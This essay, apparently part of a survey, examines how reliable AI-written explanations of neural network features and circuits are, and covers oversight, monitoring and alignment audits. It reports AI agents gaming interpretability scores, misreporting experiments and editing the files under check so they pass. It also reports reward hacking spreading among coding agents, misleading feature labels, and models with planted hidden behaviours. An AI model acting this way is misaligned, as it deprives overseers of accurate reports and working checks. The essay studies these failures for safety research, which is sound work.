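Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and this label scored 97.5% on detection. An expert had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but the expert's more complete label scored 59%. The strongest activations of a feature often follow a simple pattern, but over 98% of its activations are weaker and much messier. Experts who tried to describe all the activations wrote labels with qualifications, which seem to have led the scoring model to make mistakes.

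The experts' results are more likely to come from the score favouring short rules that a language model can apply easily than from the features themselves limiting how well any label can score. Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence here for such a limit, but the experts' results support it poorly because the experts weren't writing for the test. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score. Some of the experts' labels may also have been wrong, since the judgement that they were better comes from the researchers who ran the comparison.

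The score also changed how the agent worked. On one feature, it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times to gain about two percentage points. It had a tool for amplifying features, which could have revealed their effects on the output, but rarely used it because the results did not improve the score.

### Getting a good score without reading the label

Some tests can be passed without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The examples that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always highlighted in them but almost never in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example. The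 language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time.

Neuronpedia had not stored the highlights, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Some of their positions are uncertain, but a rule that only counts the highlighted tokens doesn't need the positions and still scored 96.9%. The language models probably weren't using the ninth-token shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Still, 84% is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. Chen recommends reporting the two scores together and repeating the test with shuffled labels. The labels do carry information, since on ordinary passages without the position clue, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' true activity when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

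The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features in two models while changing the source of the passages, the random sample, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. On three of the four tests, including detection, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Detection was still the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording of a label changed. The average score over all features hardly moved in most of these experiments, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

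### Labels that fit too many features, and features that miss their own concept

A label can predict a feature's activity but do little to identify the feature, because several features can share the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. On average, someone given a label would still have about seven features to choose from. Ordinary scoring can't detect this, because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes asking a judge to use the label to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that activate a similar one. If "plural nouns" fits both features, the judge can only guess.

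Some features also fail to respond to some examples of the concept in their label. For example, a feature may be labeled "harmful requests" because every passage that activates it contains one, yet be inactive on many other harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured this by having a language model write ten new texts similar to a feature's activating passages, without showing the model any label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

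Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So the new texts were good imitations, and the features should have activated on them. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features, which may matter most in a safety audit. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

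### When a feature is active and what it does

Even a label that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may not describe its effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active mostly on sentences about business and competition. It promotes the word "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", so amplifying it makes the model write about war. Someone who saw only the passages that activate the feature would probably label it "business competition".

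To test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model wrote some text, then did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and tried to pick the set of texts produced by amplifying the labeled feature. Labels based on activating passages generally did worse on this test than labels based on the words a feature promotes, but better at predicting when the feature is active. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. In an earlier study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions implied.

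There is a mathematical reason for the gap. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that watching a model's activations does not, in general, reveal what changing them will do. Let F(h) be the model's score for an answer when its activations are h, and let h₁ be the activations on one observed prompt. Choose a direction z at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define a second function:

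F′(h) = F(h) + z · (h − h₁)

On every observed prompt, the added term is zero, so F and F′ agree. But if an intervention shifts the activations by d, its effect on F′ differs from its effect on F by z · d. Unless d lies entirely within the directions that the data covers, we can choose z to give this difference any value, so the observations are consistent with any effect.

Anyone with access to the model can overcome this limit by calculating gradients. In tests on four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on correlations were right in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing. This is probably partly because the correlations used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

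Intervening on the model is a stronger test than predicting activity, but it can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case. Suppose one number in a model records a concept, but nothing later in the model uses that number. Changing a second number would change the output, but that number is always zero in normal use. A feature that combines the two will be active whenever the concept appears, and amplifying it will change the output through the second number. Both tests will support the label, although the model never uses the concept to produce its answer. To catch this error, a researcher has to check whether the intervention changes the output through a path the model uses on real inputs.

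### What to put in place of a missing part

When researchers disable the rest of a model to test a circuit, they can set the other parts to zero, hold them at their average activity, or give them activity from a different prompt. They can also disable whole attention heads or only particular connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices and finds that no two of the earlier circuit studies it reviews made all six the same way.

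These choices can greatly change the result. The IOI circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name when its discoverers disabled the heads outside it, but about 150% when the connections outside it were disabled instead. At 150%, the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. For a circuit that identifies which sport an athlete plays, accuracy fell to zero when activity outside the circuit was replaced with activity from other prompts instead of average activity. Average activity mostly removes information, while activity from a prompt about another athlete can push the model towards a particular wrong sport.

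A circuit's score can depend even on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Both margins total 5 points, so the circuit preserves 100% of the full model's margin. But calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Some of these choices depend on what a researcher wants to know. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit can do the whole task, including working out that the next word should be a name, while replacing everything else with its average activity on similar prompts tests only whether the circuit can choose the right name. So a coverage figure means little unless the researcher also reports how they removed the other parts.

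Another problem is that backup parts can take over when a researcher disables the main one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find such backups in the IOI circuit. Disabling one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 (chance is 0.5), depending on what replaced the head. The paper's own method, which looks for backups after disabling other heads, scored at least 0.94 with every replacement.

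The circuits themselves can also change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes some extreme scores on single prompts to how researchers define the measure, so those scores do not show that the circuit is wrong. But rewording a prompt can make the model use a different circuit, so an explanation that is right for one wording may not apply to another.

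### Having another agent redo the work

An AI-produced explanation can also misreport the experiments behind it. In *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe research agents that claimed to have disabled parts of a model when their code had not. Reading the final report would not reveal this, so the researchers built an agent that reads the code, runs it, and tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report.

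Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested this agent, MechEvalAgent, on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could not run the code. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had found and reported 51 others. In one project, the AI agent doing the research had written that its results strongly supported the IOI circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the original model's. In another, the AI agent doing the research had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation was 0.66 for those examples and 0.72 for the full set.

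Only the experts noticed that a figure reported as an average over several tasks came from a single translation task. Each project had only one human reviewer, who was also one of the paper's authors, so the comparison is rough. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and limits on file access nearly solved the problem.

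Reproducing a result shows that it came from the experiment described, but not that the experiment was a good test or that the researchers interpreted it correctly. If the second agent runs on the same language model as the first, it may draw on the same published circuit from its training data or make the same mistake.

### An error that could pass every check

| Check | It can miss | How to look for the error |
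|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | mistakes by the experts, or answers the AI remembered | use circuits built from known programs |
| Prediction of activity | labels that fit many features, wrong accounts of effects | compare similar features, then intervene |
| Prediction of an intervention's effect | effects that travel along a path the model never normally uses | trace the path on real inputs |
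| Reproduction by another agent | a bad experiment or interpretation that both agents accept | have the second agent design a different experiment |

These checks can all miss the same error if they use the same examples. Suppose an explainer studies the invented coding assistant that checks its code for security holes only when a request looks like a test. The explainer has seen the feature behind the security check only on programming exercises, so it mislabels the feature "requests for code; makes the model check for security holes". An expert who read the same exercises would agree with the label. The label would predict the feature's activity on more exercises, and amplifying the feature would make the model check its code, as the label implies. A second agent that repeated these experiments would get the same results.

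The label would still be wrong about real customers' requests, which do not activate the feature. A sensitivity test could expose the error if it included coding requests that do not look like tests. But a language model asked to imitate the feature's activating passages would probably write more programming exercises.

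## Should people rely on one AI to explain another?

Most ways of checking an AI-written explanation use more AI, whether to score the labels, write the test passages or repeat the experiments. Olah anticipated this problem in 2023, soon after OpenAI's first attempt at automatic labelling. He thought automation might be very important, since AI was improving exponentially and interpretability might need automation to keep up. But he argued that researchers should try to develop a form of interpretability that relies purely on human analysis, if at all possible.

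His main reason was that people would need grounds for trusting the AI auditor too. He expected clever ways around this to exist, but thought many would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. For example, a company might trust its auditor because it passed the company's behavioural tests. But interpretability is useful largely because it might expose a model that behaves well only during tests, and the auditor might be such a model too.

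Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and an independent audit also misses one in ten. Only one in a hundred would then get past both. But if the audit misses every dangerous model that the tests miss, it adds nothing, and one in ten still gets through.

Olah conceded that human analysis may not be enough and that interpretability may have to rely on automation. His middle ground is "AI-assisted interpretability", in which AI speeds up the research and people still verify the important parts. Some compromise like this is unavoidable for a model with 30 million features, but someone has to decide which parts are important.

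### A proof that nobody could read

Olah compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, and admitted to an aesthetic dislike of both. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none could occur in such a map. They said the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

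In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof was different in kind from earlier ones. Mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, going through every step and seeing that it follows, but nobody could do this for the computer's part. People who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that the computer and its program worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that if the theorem was proved, the idea of proof had changed to include a kind of experiment. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose results are so impressive that other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a proof. He thought relying on a computer was better than relying on Simon only because we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

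Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss how the distinction between proofs and experiments entered the dispute over the four colour theorem. The theorem was still controversial a quarter-century after the proof, according to *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001).

A more practical answer came in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof for Coq, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. People still can't survey the whole proof, but they can survey the core of this proof checker, which is short and the same for every theorem.

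In 2026, this arrangement became important for AI. OpenAI used thousands of AI agents, working for 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. By the end of the year, AI systems had written proofs of several long-standing conjectures. Mathematicians could accept some of these proofs without reading every line because Lean, another checker, had verified them.

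Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration, which Tao posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any individual to absorb fully. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages. A "village" of mathematicians might interpret an AI's proof together, as they do with human ones.

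### What a proof has that an explanation lacks

If a claim like "this model is not scheming" could be as certain as a theorem proved in Lean, a safety auditor might not mind that nobody understood the argument for it. But the comparison with proofs fails in two ways.

A theorem has an exact statement. To state "this model is not scheming" as a theorem, someone would have to define hidden goals and pretence in terms of the model's numbers, for every possible input. Feature labels are also inexact. For example, it is unclear from the label "requests for code" whether the feature should respond to a request for a spreadsheet formula. Compact proofs do have exact statements, but so far they concern the accuracy of tiny models.

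Second, nobody has a small, trusted checker for explanations. With Lean, even a careless or dishonest author can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, so people only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. The usual checker for a feature label is another large language model, which people have to trust as well. Its scores can also favour simple labels over accurate ones.

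Unlike a proved theorem, an explanation of a model can also become outdated when developers change the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise regulators to re-evaluate earlier automated analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model.

Proof checkers such as Lean let mathematicians separate checking that a result is true from understanding why, and the medallists complain about losing the understanding. For interpretability, "Simon says" is still a better comparison than Lean, because people's understanding has also been part of the checking. It is how researchers noticed that the label "Sacramento S-capitals" was misleading. If people hand all the understanding over to AI, they lose one of their ways of catching mistakes.

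### Honest mistakes and misleading answers

An AI explainer can give a wrong explanation by mistake or to mislead people, and a remedy for one problem may not work for the other.

Barez and colleagues point out that human investigators are at least partly independent of one another, while a single explainer can repeat the same systematic error on every feature it labels. But an honest explainer's errors are not aimed at the features that matter most for safety, although some may be concentrated on rare inputs. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from its average error rate, and can often fix a common fault once they find it.

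A misleading explainer could be accurate about almost every feature and wrong only about the few that reveal a danger. Its high average score would then be almost irrelevant to safety. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, found that language models could write misleading feature labels that scored about as well as reference labels.

### Explainers that fail together

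As a safeguard, people can compare answers from several AI explainers. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is reassuring only if the explainers tend to make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions they both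 got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Comparing two explainers catches fewer mistakes when their errors are correlated, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each explainer mislabels 10% of features, and each feature has three plausible wrong labels. If their errors are independent, they will choose the same wrong label for about 0.33% of features, so comparing them misses about 3% of the first explainer's mistakes. Now suppose the second explainer is also wrong on half of the features that the first gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong label in 60% of those cases. They will then share a wrong label on 3% of features, and the comparison will miss 30% of the first explainer's mistakes. The comparison is still worth doing, but it is much weaker than it would be if the errors were independent.

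Using a very different checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, called decision models, and found that the two tended to make errors in the same places. The study covered only two decision models and could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an over-literal reading of the instructions or something else. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. None of these studies tested explanations of a network's internals, but they make it unsafe to assume that different explainers are independent.

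Errors can also spread among explainers as they work. Labelling millions of features would probably involve thousands of copies of one model, which might share notes. Vaid (2026) studied a similar situation in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with about 20,000 coding agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

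When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

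The effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second of the two problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

AI explainers have an incentive to exploit flaws in their tests, like the agent that kept rewording one label to get a better score. If a shared record showed that a bad habit earned good scores, many copies of an explainer could adopt it, and their labels might then agree because of the habit. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and having honest agents give warnings before it is accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it was unmarked.

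For interpretability, it would also make sense to have explainers submit their labels before seeing anyone else's. The index would be harder to use, because its entries would not build on one another and might use different terms. A separate agent could make the wording consistent afterwards, provided that it kept the original labels for comparison.

### Weaker explainers and experiments

Another remedy is to use an older, weaker model, which people have more reason to trust because it has a longer record of use and is probably less able to plan a deception. It might also make different mistakes from the target model, since the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' study shared more errors.

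An AI explainer may not understand the model it is explaining. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it could not give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak explainer might describe the familiar parts of a stronger model well but fail on the parts that make it stronger, where new dangers are most likely to be.

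A weak model can be more useful as a checker. A strong explainer might propose that suppressing a feature will stop the target model from refusing a request. The weaker model can run that experiment and see whether the target still refuses, without needing to understand how the explainer found the feature.

Experiments are the closest thing interpretability has to a proof checker, because their results come from the target model and don't depend on who made the prediction. But an experiment covers only the inputs someone chose, which is how the invented coding assistant's faulty label could pass. The explainer therefore should not choose all the tests of its own claims, and some should come from people or from an explainer that hasn't seen the original examples.

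Barez and colleagues suggest running causal tests on a fraction of an explainer's claims and recording how many fail. They also suggest testing explainers on features whose true explanation is known. This second check should work well for catching honest mistakes, but it is less reliable against a misleading explainer, which might recognise the test and answer it correctly. Claude, for example, seems to recognise some safety tests.

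People can therefore reasonably rely on an AI explainer for specific claims that others can test, such as which feature caused a refusal. Relying on one for the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder to justify, because no single experiment can confirm that.

### How many labels would people have to check?

People can also check a random sample of the explanations. Barez and colleagues give 5% as an example. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the explanations are bad.

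Random checks are very good at measuring common errors. If 5% of a million labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 wrong ones, and will usually put the error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth. They are very bad at finding a few misleading labels. If there are N labels, b of them bad, and people check n at random, the chance of finding at least one bad label is approximately:

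chance = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵇ

The table shows the results for a million labels with ten bad ones, assuming that each check takes two minutes.

| Labels checked | Chance of finding at least one bad label | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 330 |
| 50,000 (5%) | 40% | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 3,300 |
| 259,000 | 95% | 8,600 |

A large AI company could put in 8,600 hours, a little over four years' work for one person. But the share of labels people must check stays about the same as the list grows. With ten bad labels among 30 million, people would have to check about 7.8 million, which would take one person 130 working years. If they recognised a bad label only half the time, they would have to check twice as many.

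Better methods can make each check cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to choose which images to show people who rate explanations of neurons in vision models. Together with other improvements, this method cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. Savings like these make it more practical to measure how often explainers are wrong, but people still have to check just as many labels to find ten bad ones.

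To do better than random sampling, people have to know where to look. If they could narrow the search to 10,000 labels that were certain to include all ten bad ones, 2,600 checks would give the same 95% chance. Barez and colleagues suggest that AI could label the features and human investigators could analyse those with safety-relevant descriptions. This is sensible if the explainer is honest, but if it is misleading, the dangerous features are the most likely to have harmless-sounding labels, and nobody would pick them for review.

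Olah's middle ground has the same weakness if the explainer decides which parts are important. A safer method would ignore the features' labels and choose features by their effect on the model, for instance by how much suppressing them changes its behaviour on a set of risky tasks. People would still miss features that don't affect those tasks, so they should also do some random checks.

### How people judge a plausible explanation

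These calculations assume that people recognise a bad explanation when they see one. Studies of AI advice suggest that they often don't.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

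| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers in general, and did not help them reject wrong ones. Arguments on both sides seemed to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the gap between 54% and 58% could easily be chance, and even the gap between 58% and 47% is uncertain.

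Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments, which a second model wrote after the first had answered, but only 56.5% of the time for the first model's own written reasoning. People's sense that they understand is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

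Length can add to the problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A very long explanation may therefore reassure people without good reason. But people's judgements improved when the wording reflected how confident the model was, so an explainer should say which of its claims are doubtful.

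Information from inside a model can also raise trust without improving judgement. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Half of them saw a colourful chart, based on the model's activations, that predicted traits such as empathy and sycophancy. These people trusted their chatbots more and rated the chart as very helpful, but there was no evidence that they anticipated unintended behaviour any better. The participants were members of the public, and such a chart may not raise interpretability experts' trust as easily.

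Other results are less discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations had no clear effect on whether people caught the AI's errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be chance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People did not rely on wrong advice more with these explanations than without any, perhaps because they could more easily notice when the evidence and the argument didn't match.

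People who check an AI's account of a network could similarly see the passages and experiments behind a label, along with the best case that the label is wrong, before deciding whether to accept it. Barez and colleagues add that these experts should not know which explanations have already passed other checks, since that could influence their judgement. But *Show me the evidence* warns that people may find it harder to spot misleading explanations when the evidence is longer or more complex, as it would be for most features of a large model.

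## Which safety tasks need only answers, not a full explanation?

People who can test an AI explainer's answers can use them without understanding the whole model. Whether answers are enough depends on the task. A developer who wants to know why a model refused one request needs to understand only a tiny part of it, but a regulator who wants to be sure the model has no hidden goals might need an account of nearly all of it.

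### One part in a million

Sharkey wrote, in reply to Greenblatt's second estimate of how long a full manual would be, that the accuracy people need depends on what they want to do. To audit a model for deception, they might only have to identify its deception circuits and detect when those circuits are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. But interpretability methods that are robust to training might require explaining almost all of it.

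The 0.0001% figure is illustrative, not measured. Greenblatt thought that, with the help of human concepts, the manual might be the length of 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. If both figures were right, the relevant part would fill about a tenth of one copy. The same percentage of 30 million features would be 30 features.

Finding the right 30 features takes much more work than reading about them. If an auditor finds some deception circuits and sees one become active, that is useful whatever the rest of the network does. But to conclude from their inactivity that the model is not deceiving anyone, the auditor has to know that the other 99.9999% of the network contains no deception circuits.

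### Catching a schemer or clearing an honest model

The same difference was central to the 2023 debate on the usefulness of interpretability. Greenblatt doubted that interpretability could provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, but thought it could be much easier to provide evidence that a model is scheming. If the methods worked well, researchers could use them to find inputs on which the model tries to take over.

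If an explanation suggests an input to test, anyone with access could run the model on it and see what it does. The model's behaviour would be the evidence, so the explanation could be incomplete or even wrong. An explainer with low coverage can therefore be useful for investigation, since a false lead wastes some time but no one has to trust the explanation.

Greenblatt also listed ways in which an explanation might be useful despite leaving out much of the model, with a concern about each.

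| Hope | Greenblatt's concern |
|---|---|
| Explain only the parts that matter for safety, but explain them very well | It seems very hard to understand those parts without the others |
| Explain tasks on which a strong model far outperforms a weaker one | These tasks involve so much of the model that a partial explanation will fail at them |
| Rule out bad behaviour without much understanding, as people can by reading a model's written reasoning | There is no particular reason to expect the unexplained part to be harmless |
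| Settle for less ambitious uses | Reverse engineering from the smallest parts upwards may not be the best method for them |
| Try interpretability on practical tasks and see if it helps | Researchers need to do this soon, and tests for scheming are hard to build |
| Wait for larger models, which might be easier to explain | Larger models will probably be harder to explain |

Even if a partial explanation helps with less ambitious uses and practical tasks, a simpler method might help more, so the concerns about these uses are not really about coverage. Greenblatt was happy for funders to support interpretability before it could compete with simpler methods, but wanted researchers to compare them.

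### Monitoring a model in use

Oliver Habryka, who moderated the debate, suggested using interpretability as a warning system. If a model's features for murder and deception became active when it was asked a harmless question, that would be informative, even though the system would miss most deception.

Another participant replied that it would be more effective to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A probe must be trained on examples of deception, but it doesn't need a dictionary of features or an explanation. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but would trust a suitable autoencoder feature somewhat more.

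A monitor can work without anyone reading the explanation, but it has to be accurate. If a service answers a billion prompts a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, the monitor will raise a million false alarms a day. Developers can measure that rate on ordinary conversations, but it is much harder to measure how often the monitor misses real cases, because they have few to test it on.

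Probes also depend on labels, and sometimes nobody can supply the right ones, a problem Sam Marks raised in a comment on the debate. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". The two features agree on any examples that people can label, so a probe trained on those examples might have learned either. Marks thought a rough understanding of the model could distinguish them. Developers could accept a statement only if every candidate feature classifies it as true, or they could drop the candidates that depend on features for social reasoning.

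Marks pointed to a similar success with an image classifier that had learned to rely on irrelevant clues in pictures of birds. Researchers worked out roughly which attention heads handled texture, colour and location, then removed the ones most likely to mislead the classifier. It then generalised as they wanted, without better labels.

Greenblatt found the idea fairly reasonable but suspected that the bird task was easy enough for the classifier to do even with much of its network removed. Requiring every feature to agree also rejects more true statements as the number of features grows. If each feature independently rejects 5% of true statements, about 60% will pass with ten features, and hardly any will pass with the 30,000 truth-like features that Greenblatt worried about.

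Greenblatt suggested combining the two methods. Developers could train several different truth probes, look at which features each one depends on, and keep the probes whose connections look right. Marks said it would be very exciting if this worked. The combined method would require explaining only what feeds into a few probes, which is far less than explaining the whole model.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

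Auditing experiments provide the comparison Greenblatt asked for. Researchers train a flaw into a model, then test whether investigators who don't know what the flaw is can find it, with and without tools for examining the model's internals.

In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, the hidden flaw was a goal of pleasing the reward models that score a model's replies during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

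Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

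The improvement from pooling is smaller than it sounds. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the pooling step did not always recognise the right answer. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

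Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

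| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words the agent chooses, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

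The best tools worked because a second AI tried many prompts, without looking inside the model. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that did look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and then with the milder method against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

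Honesty steering did so badly partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Even accurate information did not always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The agent saw autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Even if an explanation contains the right entry and the AI tool finds it, the audit will still fail if the tool doesn't know what to ask next.

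In other cases internal tools helped a great deal. For one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with an autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two prompting tools. Behavioural methods don't always do better, though. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which auditors who could only observe behaviour could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

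### Evidence lost in the summary

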